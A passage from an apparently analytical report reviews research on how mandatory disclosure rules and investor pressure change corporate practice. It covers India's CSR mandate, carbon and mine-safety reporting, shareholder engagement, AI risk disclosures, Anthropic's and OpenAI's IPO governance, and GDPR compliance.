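The main weakness is the data. Most firms did not have to disclose CSR spending before the law took effect, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero, so some firms that seem to have started spending may only have started reporting. When the researchers used only firms that had given a figure, they still found an increase of about 15%.

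Since fines explain so little, companies may have complied because they wanted to avoid publishing an excuse, felt bound to obey the law, or feared that the government would tighten it. They do not seem to have expected to profit from the spending. In August 2010, when the government first announced the plan and investors expected it to be strictly compulsory, firms just above the profit threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their value compared with firms just below it. A permanent 2% charge on profits would lower a company's value by about 2%, so investors apparently expected the spending to bring in little and the paperwork to cost extra. The loss fell mainly on firms that did not advertise, which had less use for public goodwill.

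### When a floor becomes a target

India's stock market regulator already required the 100 largest listed companies to disclose their CSR spending, so those companies' figures from before and after the law are more reliable. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete data for 55 profitable companies. The 45 that had spent less than 2% of profit raised their average from about 0.8% to 1.5%, while the ten that had spent 2% or more cut theirs from about 2.7% to 2.2%. The first group increased its spending by 8.5 billion rupees and the second reduced its spending by 3.4 billion, offsetting about 40% of the increase.

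All 55 companies were subject to the law, so there is no comparison group to show whether unusually high spenders would have cut back, and unusually low spenders caught up, without it. But companies spending between 1% and 2% raised their spending by 0.4 percentage points, whereas a drift back towards their usual average of about 1% should have lowered it. Companies also bunched tightly at 2% in 2015, which chance would not produce.

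Dharmapala and Khanna offer several explanations. Spending may have been a way to signal responsibility. If responsible companies spend 4% of profit and others spend nothing, customers can tell them apart. Once the law moves the others to 2%, the responsible companies might have to spend 8% to stand out as clearly. If that costs too much, they settle for 2% as well. The 2% figure may also become a focal point that everyone treats as the proper amount. Dharmapala and Khanna compare it with a 1993 US tax rule that limited how much executive pay companies could deduct. Some companies that had paid their chief executives less than the $1 million limit then raised salaries to meet it. Finally, managers who gave out of conviction may lose interest when giving becomes a duty.

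Later research on more companies supports the signalling explanation. In *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (2023), Tantri summarises his study with Shivaram Rajgopal, which covers the five years before and the five years after the law. Companies that had spent more than 2% of profit on CSR cut their average from 10.8% to about 3.6%. They also raised their advertising spending by about 25%, roughly the amount they had saved on CSR, possibly to replace the lost publicity. One executive, quoted in Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), said that giving had once built the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance."

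The fall from 10.8% to 3.6% overstates the law's effect, because generous companies that were too small for the rule also cut their spending sharply. After comparing the two groups, Rajgopal and Tantri attribute to the law a reduction of about 30% of the companies' earlier average spending in rupees. Summaries of their research differ on total CSR spending. Tantri reports that it rose by 82% because so many more companies began spending, while Columbia Business School reports that it fell. Columbia's 33% figure is for companies that had been spending heavily, so it is not evidence that the total fell.

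*Choosing beyond compliance over dormancy* (Jain, Desai and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this research. It finds that companies with high voluntary spending tended to embrace the 2% requirement and even exceed it. Both findings can be true, since a company that cuts its spending from 10.8% to 3.6% still spends more than the law requires. Whether its spending looks admirable or disappointing depends on whether the researcher compares it with the legal requirement or with what the company spent before.

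A legal minimum does not always lead good performers to do less. The pulp mills in the last section kept their pollution well below their permit limits because the margin helped them avoid accidental violations and keep their neighbours' goodwill. Indian companies had less reason to give more than the law required once customers could no longer take generosity as a sign of character. Companies are therefore more likely to treat a minimum as a target if they had exceeded it mainly to look better than their rivals than if exceeding it brings them some other benefit.

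### Compulsory reports in China and Europe

Charitable giving is a poor stand-in for a risk practice, because a company can fund a school and still pollute a river. Reporting rules are closer to what AI regulators have in mind. In 2008, China required companies in two stock exchange indices, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, to publish corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports, but the rule did not require them to spend anything.

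Chen, Hung and Wang (2018), in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, compared these companies with others that did not have to report, from 2006 to 2011. The covered companies became less profitable as their sales fell and their costs rose. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the companies closed some production and spent more on staff and pollution control. Pollution also fell most in the cities with the highest share of covered companies. According to HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), industrial waste water in these cities fell by 28% over the period and sulphur dioxide by 24%. If these figures are simple before-and-after changes, some of the reduction would have happened without the rule.

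The study's main weakness is that it measures pollution by city, so it can't show that the companies that published reports became cleaner. Any other clean-up campaign in cities with many large listed companies could produce the same pattern. State-owned companies also accounted for most of the fall in profits, but pollution fell less in cities where many of the covered companies were state-owned, which complicates the idea that the lost profits paid for cleaner air.

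Companies may also improve what they have to report by neglecting something else. China later required some companies to report what they did to reduce poverty, on top of their general social and environmental reporting. Jiang, Kang and colleagues, in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, found that these companies spent more on fighting poverty than comparable companies, but also polluted more. The increase in pollution was greater among companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition, so they may have paid for the poverty work by neglecting pollution control.

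The EU passed a similar law, the CSR Directive, in 2014. It required large listed companies to report on non-financial matters from the 2017 financial year. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies covered by the directive increased their CSR activities, starting before it applied. This is an anticipation effect, like the pulp mills' early investments.

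Because of the early start, the law's estimated effect depends on which year researchers use as the baseline. Suppose covered companies score 50 on a scale of CSR activity in 2014, 56 in 2016 and 60 in 2018, while other companies stay at 50. A researcher would credit the law with 4 points using 2016 as the baseline, but 10 using 2014. However, a longer period makes it more likely that something else caused part of the change. CSR activity is also a weaker measure than pollution or injuries, because a company can launch programmes without reducing harm.

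### Facts that were already public

In two cases, the law required companies to publish facts that anyone could already find. Researchers can therefore test whether it matters where a fact appears.

Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. A European register already listed the emissions of each large industrial site, because those sites took part in the EU's carbon market. But a reader who wanted a company's total had to find out which sites it owned and add up their emissions.

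Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared 24 UK companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries. They used the register's emissions figures from 2009 to 2018. Outside verifiers checked these figures in the same way before and after the disclosure mandate. The study excluded power stations because the UK introduced a separate carbon charge for them in 2013. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per euro of sales fell by about 10%, so they had not simply produced less, and their profit margins did not change significantly.

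With only 24 companies in the covered group, a few large emitters could considerably affect the result. The estimate also depends on how researchers treat closures. Downar and colleagues excluded sites that had shut down, even temporarily, and found much larger reductions when they included them. A company might close a high-emitting plant to lower its published emissions, or because the plant was losing money. In an earlier draft with the same title, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) put the reduction at 14% to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16%, but relied partly on voluntarily reported emissions and outside estimates.

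UK companies kept their lead for about two years, and then the gap closed. The public may have lost interest once the totals were no longer news. Alternatively, the comparison companies may have caught up because the EU directive was about to apply to them, and Fiechter and colleagues found that companies responded to it early. In that case, the UK rule may have had a lasting effect that no longer shows up in the comparison.

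The other case concerns safety in US mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published those records. In an early version of a study published in 2017, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that safety citations and injuries at mines owned by SEC-registered companies both fell by about 11% relative to other mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, puts the fall in injuries at 13% and the number of registered owners at 151.

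A mine owner could lower the injury figures by failing to report injuries, but inspectors issue the citations, so the fall in both measures suggests that safety improved. Productivity also seems to have declined, as one would expect if miners were working more carefully. The comparison group is the weak point because companies registered with the SEC are often larger and better known than other mine owners. If journalists or inspectors began to watch large mining companies more closely at about the same time, the study's estimate of the reporting rule's effect would include the effect of that scrutiny.

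### Who responds to the information?

These laws compelled companies to publish figures, which could reduce emissions or prevent accidents only if someone reacted to them or managers expected a reaction. That reaction could come from customers, neighbours, investors, competitors, governments or the company's own managers. The studies differ in how well they can separate the effects of these groups.

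The British and American rules gave regulators no new facts about emissions or mine safety, so companies probably didn't improve out of fear that a regulator would discover something. Johnson, by contrast, could not rule out fear of enforcement in his study of OSHA's press releases. Pressure from neighbours probably doesn't explain the British result either. Carbon dioxide does no particular harm to people who live near a factory, so companies had less reason to fear the local anger that pulp mills faced.

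The mine study gives the clearest evidence about investors, because they are the main readers of financial reports. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early paper on the same rule, found that companies lost 0.39% of their value on average when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to remove miners from a dangerous area. Investors who already followed the public safety record would have had little reason to react. Even so, the study doesn't prove that pressure from investors made the mines safer. Managers may instead have paid more attention to safety because they had to report the figures under their own names.

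The same objection applies to the UK rule. A company's board must approve the report, and directors can be fined if they recklessly fail to comply. A director who first saw the company's total emissions in a draft could order cuts before anyone outside had read it. Jouvenot and Krueger tried to identify the outside pressures, and another version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the cuts to institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. It also reports that share prices rose for companies with low emissions for their industry and fell for those with high emissions. These price changes are good evidence that investors cared about emissions, but they don't show how much of the reduction investors caused.

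In China, the government may have been the main audience for CSR disclosures. HKUST reports that companies under greater government control spent more on CSR, especially on staff protection and public relations, and Chen and colleagues concluded that political and social motives mattered more than economic ones. *Does Disclosure Mandate Affect Firms Contribution to Poverty Alleviation* argues that Chinese companies respond to disclosure rules mainly to win favourable treatment from regulators and avoid their scrutiny. Political goodwill is part of a company's reputation, but a company that courts officials because they can punish it is also responding to state power. Reputational and legal pressure are therefore harder to separate in China than in the mine study.

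The EU result is the least informative about who responds, but companies that changed before 2017 could not have been reacting to criticism of their mandatory reports, because they had not yet published any. They must have either expected a reaction or started preparing because they knew the duty was coming. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need to compare companies that disclose the same facts to different audiences, for example some to investors and others only to their boards.

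### What happens when a mandate shrinks

If law sustains a practice, companies should begin to abandon it when the law is removed. India provided a related test in July 2019, when the finance minister announced that failing to comply with the CSR rules would become a criminal offence. She withdrew the plan in August. According to Tantri, shares in covered companies fell by 1.2% on the announcement and appeared to recover after the reversal. Investors thought a stricter penalty would cost companies money, but the episode lasted only five weeks, which was too short to observe any change in spending.

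The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) replaced the 2014 rules with more detailed ones. It originally covered listed companies and any large company that met two of three conditions: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. EU governments and the European Parliament negotiated cuts during 2025 and reached a provisional agreement on 9 December, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The amended law took effect on 18 March 2026. It applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). A manufacturer with 1,200 employees and turnover of €300 million is therefore no longer covered.

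If signalling explains India's results, some of these companies should keep reporting. When every large company must publish a sustainability report, publishing one does little to set a responsible company apart. Once most can stop, those that continue stand out again. However, many companies have already paid for the staff and software to collect the data, so they might also continue simply because reporting now costs them little.

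Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now* explains that each member state may decide whether to exempt, for the 2025 and 2026 financial years, companies that already had to report under the first stage of the CSRD but fall below the new thresholds. Researchers could compare similar companies in countries that grant the exemption and countries that do not. If emissions or injuries rose only among the exempt companies, this would be good evidence that the legal duty had been limiting them. If exempt companies stopped publishing reports but their conduct stayed the same, the reports had probably added little to the pressures the companies already faced.

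## Investor pressure, from carbon emissions to AI

Share prices moved when British companies published their carbon emissions and when American mines reported imminent dangers, but the researchers could not show that investors made those companies improve. Other studies test investors' influence more directly by examining what companies do after shareholders ask for a change, after responsible funds receive more money, and after capital becomes more expensive.

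Investors can influence a company through three channels:

- **Voting and private talks.** Shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States such votes are usually advisory, so managers may ignore even a majority. Large investors can also write to managers or meet them in private, which researchers call engagement.
- **Selling shares.** An investor can sell, or threaten to. But every seller needs a buyer, and if the buyer pays the same price and has no interest in the issue, the company has no reason to change.
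- **The price of capital.** If enough investors avoid a company, its share price falls and new money costs more. A company that needs $1 billion must issue 10 million shares at $100 each, but 12.5 million at $80, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business.

### What happens when shareholders ask

In *Do Institutional Investors Drive Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2018) studied 3,277 companies in 41 countries outside the United States from 2004 to 2013. They compared each company's institutional ownership, the share held by investors such as pension and mutual funds, with its environmental and social scores the following year. An increase of 16.8 percentage points in institutional ownership, a typical difference between companies, was associated with a 4.5% higher environmental score and a 2.1% higher social score. If the owners had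 signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment, which commit them to raise environmental and social issues with companies, the same increase was associated with a 13% higher environmental score.

Dyck and colleagues found that past institutional ownership predicted later scores, but not the reverse, which suggests that institutions were not simply choosing companies that already behaved well. They also studied the aftermath of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which a BP well spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The spill suddenly made weak environmental policies look expensive to shareholders in oil and mining companies. Over the next two years, environmental scores in these industries rose more at companies where institutions had owned a larger share before the spill. Social scores did not follow this pattern, which makes a general improvement in management a less likely explanation.

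The investors seem to have worked mostly in private. In Canada, where the researchers could trace public proposals, shareholders made only 147 environmental and social proposals at 53 companies over the whole period. Companies acted on, or held productive talks about, 45% of the environmental proposals and 21% of the social ones. Only 6% of the successful environmental proposals came to a vote, because investors usually used proposals as leverage in negotiations.

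One large investor gave researchers its own records of such negotiations. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises the resulting study, which Karakaş wrote with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li. The study covers 2,152 series of contacts with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. Companies made the requested change in 18% of cases overall, 24% when the request was about corporate governance and 13% when it was environmental or social. Successful requests took about a year and a half on average.

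After successful engagements, the companies' shares returned 7.1% more over a year than those of similar-sized companies, while unsuccessful engagements had no detectable effect. The changes themselves may not have caused the higher returns, because managers who agree to a sensible request may also be better at running the business, and some would have made the change anyway.

Requests were more likely to succeed at companies that depended on their reputation, especially if the request was environmental or social. The investor also succeeded more often when it worked with other shareholders or outside groups. Investors may therefore succeed partly by pointing to a reputational loss that the company already fears, which makes it hard to separate the effect of investor pressure from that of reputation.

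Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan studied risk disclosure, a practice closer to those at issue in AI. In *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks* (2021), they followed 265 large US companies from 2010 to 2016, when the law did not specifically require companies to report how climate change might harm their business. Each year CDP, a London non-profit, asked companies about three types of climate risk: regulatory, physical and other. Companies disclosed an average of 2.2 types. After receiving an environmental shareholder proposal, they disclosed about 0.1 more on average, an increase of 4.6% to 4.7%.

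Shareholders may target companies that are already becoming more open. To account for this, Flammer and colleagues looked at "waves", in which one investor sends the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. An investor that writes to its whole portfolio is probably not reacting to recent changes at any one company. With this method, the estimated effect was more than three times as large, at about 0.35 of a risk type, or 16%.

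The study concludes that long-term institutional investors have the most influence. Their proposals raised disclosure by 0.15, while those from short-term institutions had no measurable effect, but the estimates are so imprecise that chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The evidence is stronger that shareholder proposals can lead to more disclosure even though most of them lose the vote. The study did not measure whether the companies then reduced their risks.

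### Picking good companies or changing them

*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether funds marketed as socially responsible improve the companies they own, as 81% of the funds in its sample claimed to do. It used 18 measures, including toxic releases, workplace injuries, the make-up of the board, and employees' reviews of their employers.

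Companies in which responsible funds' ownership share was one standard deviation higher produced about 48% less pollution per dollar of sales. They also had better employee reviews and fewer employee injuries. These correlations alone don't establish that the funds caused the differences.

To test whether the funds had caused any of this, Heath and colleagues used the research firm Morningstar's star ratings of mutual funds. Investors put more money into funds with more stars. Two funds on either side of a rating cut-off may have almost the same record, yet the one with the extra star receives more money and buys more shares. This is a version of the regression discontinuity design described earlier. If responsible funds change companies, the companies whose shares they buy with the extra money should improve.

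The researchers found no significant change in companies' pollution, safety, board diversity or employee satisfaction, even two or three years later. Funds that claimed to engage with companies did no better than funds that made no such claim, and the extra money did not lead to more environmental or social proposals. The researchers' calculations suggest that the sample was large enough to detect a meaningful effect. The companies in these portfolios therefore had good records because the funds chose companies that already had them.

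The funds chose companies that already behaved well and gave no preference to those that had recently improved. A heavy polluter that cut its pollution by a third would usually still pollute too much for the funds to buy it. In the decision rule, the benefit *B* of improving was therefore close to zero unless the company could reach the top group.

These results seem to contradict those of Dyck and colleagues, who measured broad scores rather than injuries and toxic releases. A company can raise some scores by adopting a policy. But the different measures may not explain the conflict, because Heath and colleagues also tested ratings and found no improvement when responsible funds bought more shares.

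Investors' nationality explains more of the disagreement. Dyck and colleagues found that, among companies outside the United States, only European institutions raised companies' scores. When they repeated the analysis for US companies, they found no significant effect from US investors, but a strong one from foreign investors whose home countries put a high value on environmental and social conduct. Heath and colleagues studied mutual funds that invest in US companies, where both studies' results imply little change. Investor pressure is therefore a poor predictor unless one knows who the investors are and whether they ask companies for anything.

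### Making capital more expensive for polluters

Investors who avoid polluters hope to punish them by raising their cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that this can make polluters pollute more. They measured how companies' greenhouse gas emissions change with their financing costs. Dirty companies became dirtier when capital became more expensive, while cheaper capital made almost no difference to clean companies' emissions.

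Companies with low emissions have little left to cut. In an earlier draft with the same title, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) compare the insurer Travelers, which emitted about one ton of carbon per million dollars of revenue in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a maker of building materials that emitted about 1,000 tons. If Travelers eliminated its emissions, the reduction per dollar of revenue would equal that from a 0.1% cut at Martin Marietta. Across their sample, the dirtiest fifth of companies emitted 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the cleanest fifth.

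Dirty companies react badly because clean equipment costs money now and pays off later. A project that pays *C* next year, with payments growing at rate *g* for ever, is worth

**C / (r − g)**

where *r* is the company's cost of capital. Suppose an old plant would pay $10 million every year, and a cleaner one $5 million next year, growing by 5% a year. At a cost of capital of 10%, each is worth $100 million and the company has no preference. At 12%, the old plant is worth about $83 million and the cleaner one about $71 million, so the company keeps the old plant. A company close to bankruptcy has even more reason to prefer quick returns.

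In their data, heavy polluters reduced their emissions after good financial results and increased them when they were in financial distress. A company's own decisions might affect both its profits and its emissions, so the researchers also used the returns of other companies in the same industry and found the same pattern. The changes were larger over longer periods.

Most of these changes in financing costs were unrelated to responsible investors. The argument assumes that companies would react to a boycott as they did to these changes, but a boycott could give them a reason to cut emissions if investors promised to return afterwards. Hartzmark and Shue found little sign of this incentive. Responsible funds rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easy for a company that emits almost nothing, and continued to avoid heavy polluters that had made large reductions. Hartzmark and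 Shue warn that their finding does not establish the overall effect of sustainable investing, since other forces may offset it.

This qualifies the decision rule in the first section. A larger penalty leads a company to adopt a practice only if the practice reduces the penalty. If investors avoid a cement maker whatever it does, the higher cost of capital gives it no reason to cut emissions and leaves it with less money to do so.

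### AI as a risk to shareholders

Most large American companies now tell investors that AI could harm their business. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named AI as a material risk in annual reports available by mid-August 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The number of companies doing so rose from 14 to 63 in finance and from 5 to 47 in health care.

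Reputational risk was the most common concern, at 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Companies worried about AI projects that fail to deliver, chatbots that embarrass them in front of customers, and leaks of private data. Regulation appeared less often; 41 companies described the difficulty of planning around changing rules. Some of the reputational damage companies describe would come from a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit, and the lawyers who draft filings don't need to rank the risks, so these counts don't show that reputation worries companies more than law.

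Naming a risk also takes little effort. US securities law requires listed companies to describe material risks and lets investors sue over misleading statements, so a company has good reason to list anything that might go wrong. In *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, a law firm's analysis of the same figures, Lee (2025) calls the drafting of these sections "inherently defensive" and says companies often look at what their peers have written. Once most banks mention AI, a bank that leaves it out looks careless. The jump from 12% to 72% could therefore reflect imitation and fear of lawsuits as well as growing use of AI.

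In *Constructing Legitimacy Through AI Disclosure*, a master's thesis on the 2024 filings of 100 companies, Sage (2025) also interprets AI disclosures as attempts to appear legitimate. Technology companies and others under close scrutiny wrote more about AI and emphasized its risks more. Companies outside the United States more often stressed ethics and regulatory compliance. Both patterns suggest that companies tailor their disclosures to the people scrutinizing them. Every company in the sample mentioned AI, so the thesis can't show why a company would not mention it.

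A company can warn shareholders in a risk factor that its chatbot might give dangerous advice without ever testing the chatbot, so the warning is evidence of adoption only on paper. Lee recommends records that would be better evidence of risk management, such as pre-release tests with defined thresholds, continuous monitoring after release, and a trail of who approved what. Annual reports rarely need to include these records, so an investor who reads only the risk section can't tell whether a company with a carefully written disclosure also manages the risk carefully.

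### Shareholder proposals on AI

Some shareholders have asked technology companies to do more than list the risks of AI. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal by the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. At Microsoft that December, about 36% supported a report on how the company obtains data for AI. Proposals at Alphabet and Meta that year for reports on misinformation from generative AI each won less than a fifth of the vote.

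The lower figures at Alphabet and Meta understate how much other investors supported the proposals. Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, own special shares with ten votes each, which give them a majority of the votes. If a founder casts 60% of all votes against a proposal, only 40% remain, so a result of 20% means that half of the other votes were in favour. Apple and Microsoft have no such shares, so votes there are a better guide to what investors want.

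Founder control also makes shareholder proposals less threatening. Managers at an ordinary company may give way after a proposal wins 37% of the vote, because the same shareholders could later oppose the re-election of directors. Flammer and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil agreed to report on its climate risks after 63% of the vote went against management in a non-binding 2017 ballot. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, can choose Meta's whole board even if most outside shareholders oppose him.

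It is hard to credit any later change at these companies to the votes. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet's subsidiary Google had already promised the White House in 2023 to publish more about their AI systems, so a new transparency report might be a response to that promise instead. The proposals also mostly asked for reports, so even if they had fully succeeded, their direct result would have been more disclosure. Reporting can still lead managers to change the practices they report on, as with the UK's carbon rule.

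### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Among frontier developers, the clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A company must file an S-1 with the US stock market regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to a chart in Mills' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), the risk section of Anthropic's filing has 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta's 15,600.

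Anthropic's IPO filing warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also lists damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about risks to people other than investors and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The filing focuses on investors because securities law protects people who buy shares. A harm belongs in the filing if it could reduce the value of their investment.

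Length is also a poor measure of emphasis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants investors to see a company with a great mission that is otherwise as normal as possible. If he is right, the company has already changed what it says because it expects pressure from investors, but that is not evidence that it has changed how it tests its models.

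Investors who buy Anthropic's shares will have little power to demand changes. The founders hold a special Class F share, which Mowshowitz expects will let them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust meant to keep the company to its public mission, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. If enough founders leave, the trust takes over. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, however, and doubts that it is designed to protect AI safety.

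OpenAI submitted its own S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and had not decided when to list its shares, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Because the filing is confidential, the public cannot read its risk section. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI is controlled by a non-profit. A brief report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), says that the non-profit owns 26% of the ordinary shares, plus a special class, Class N, that lets it choose almost the entire board. The non-profit also has the final say on safety and security decisions and must put its charitable mission before the share price.

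The same report presents this arrangement as a risk to investors, who would carry obligations to the public that competitors' shareholders do not. More than 50 non-profit groups wrote to the regulator to demand that OpenAI disclose such risks in full. For the public, the main purpose of the structure is the power to put safety before profit. An investor may reasonably see that power as a reason to pay less for the shares, in which case companies with weaker safeguards can raise capital more cheaply.

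### Do investors push for speed?

Critics of the stock market listings fear that shareholders will make developers move faster. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed for listings within a fortnight, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). The timing is consistent with this fear, but competition could have produced it without pressure from investors, since a privately owned developer would face the same rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down alone. It accepts outside evaluators inside the company, but says that any slowdown must apply to the whole industry.

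Money gives investors some influence even without votes. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It can therefore refuse an impatient shareholder, but it has also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, and its cash covers only about 16% of that. It needs either fast-growing sales or more capital, and a long delay to a new model would threaten both.

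The research on polluters suggests that withholding capital from an AI developer might not make it safer. Safety research, like cleaner equipment, costs money now and brings most of its benefits later. If AI developers respond to expensive capital as heavy polluters do, a boycott by cautious investors would lead them to release products sooner and cut long-term research. Nobody has tested this on AI companies. But expensive capital might also stop a developer from training its most dangerous models, whereas a cement maker can keep an old plant running cheaply.

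Some investors also have a financial reason to favour caution. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion but avoids expected losses, for example from cyberattacks, of $200 million for the developer and $3 billion for other listed companies. An investor who owns 5% of the developer and nothing else loses $40 million from the delay. An index fund that owns 5% of every listed company gains $110 million. The fund should therefore support the delay, even though the developer's share price would fall.

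This argument has two gaps. First, the fund's calculation omits harm to people and institutions that the stock market doesn't price, which may be most of the harm from the most severe risks. Second, the fund may not act on its interest. Heath and colleagues point out that fund managers have little incentive to pay for improving a company, since they earn good ratings and attract customers mostly by choosing shares well. In the Dyck study, pension funds raised companies' scores wherever they were based, but other investors did so only if they came from countries with strong public expectations about conduct.

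Anthropic's founders control the company, so shareholders would have to persuade them whether they wanted faster releases or more testing. Shareholder votes are therefore unlikely to predict Anthropic's risk practices. The non-profit's powers over OpenAI would have a similar effect if it used them. At both companies, investors would influence safety mainly through the price they pay for shares, and they can reward care this way only if they can tell from outside which developer is more careful.

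## Privacy practice under the GDPR

Regulators, like investors, can struggle to tell from outside which companies are careful. Some duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) produce a document that anyone can read, while others concern what companies do with data on their own computers, which is harder for outsiders to check. The law began to apply to millions of companies at once on 25 May 2018, so researchers can compare both kinds of practice before and after that date.

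### What the law requires

The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, such as an email address or IP address. It applies to companies based in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A company may use personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as the person's consent.

The GDPR imposes duties at all three levels of adoption described in the first section. A company must publish certain facts in "clear and plain language", including what it uses people's data for and what rights they have. Internally, it must keep records of how it uses data, assess risky uses in advance and notify the regulator of breaches. In its conduct, it may collect only the data it needs and must correct or delete data when people have a right to this.

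An older EU law requires websites to ask for consent before storing non-essential cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a visitor. The GDPR set a stricter standard for that consent. Visitors must make an active and informed choice, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and in Germany each state has its own. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) notes that fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. The higher figure applies, so a company with revenue of €1 billion could owe €40 million. India's fines for ignoring its CSR law were trivial by comparison.

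The chance of a fine was small, however. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites a survey in which 21 of 30 national authorities reported too little money, staff or technology. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none to websites over cookies until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In the decision rule, the early GDPR had a very large *F* and a very small *p*<sub>F</sub>. If the company with revenue of €1 billion put its chance of the maximum fine at one in a thousand, its expected loss was only €40,000.

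### New policies, old tracking

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, more than 6,500 sites in all. Between January and the end of May 2018, the share with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5%, and the share with a cookie notice from 46.1% to 62.1%. Privacy policies spread fastest where they had been less common, as in Latvia, where the share rose from 59.9% to 75.6%.

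The EU passed the law in 2016 to give companies two years to prepare, but most waited for the deadline, and half of the sites changed their policies in the month before it took effect. Progress nearly stopped after May. The pulp mills had responded to expected rules years in advance, but they needed years to build treatment plants, while a company can rewrite a policy in days. The rush before the deadline is good evidence that the law caused the changes, since customers' attitudes would have shifted more gradually.

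Tracking changed much less. Degeling and colleagues found that sites used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services in January, with no significant change by June. The average number of cookies from other companies also stayed at about 5.4. Nearly 150 sites stopped using trackers and 37 began to wait for the visitor's consent, but 73 sites displayed a cookie notice without a privacy policy.

The policies also became longer. In Degeling and colleagues' sample, the average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018. Linden and colleagues compared 6,278 English-language policies from before and after the law and found that EU websites' policies became 35% longer and that more of them explained how long the company kept data. About 25% of the EU policies described the company's practices more specifically than before, but 23% did so less specifically. Policies in a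 worldwide sample also grew by 25%, so websites outside the EU are a poor comparison group for measuring the law's effect on length.

Official evaluations can miss the gap between companies' documents and their conduct. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* that the European Commission declared the law an overall success after two years, citing a survey of public awareness and figures on regulators' activity. Neither measures whether companies handle data more carefully.

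Consent pop-ups show how a company can adopt the form of a practice and defeat its purpose. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular UK websites in September 2019, all of which used one of the five leading brands of consent software. The study checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to give consent by a clear action, rejecting all tracking had to take no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent.

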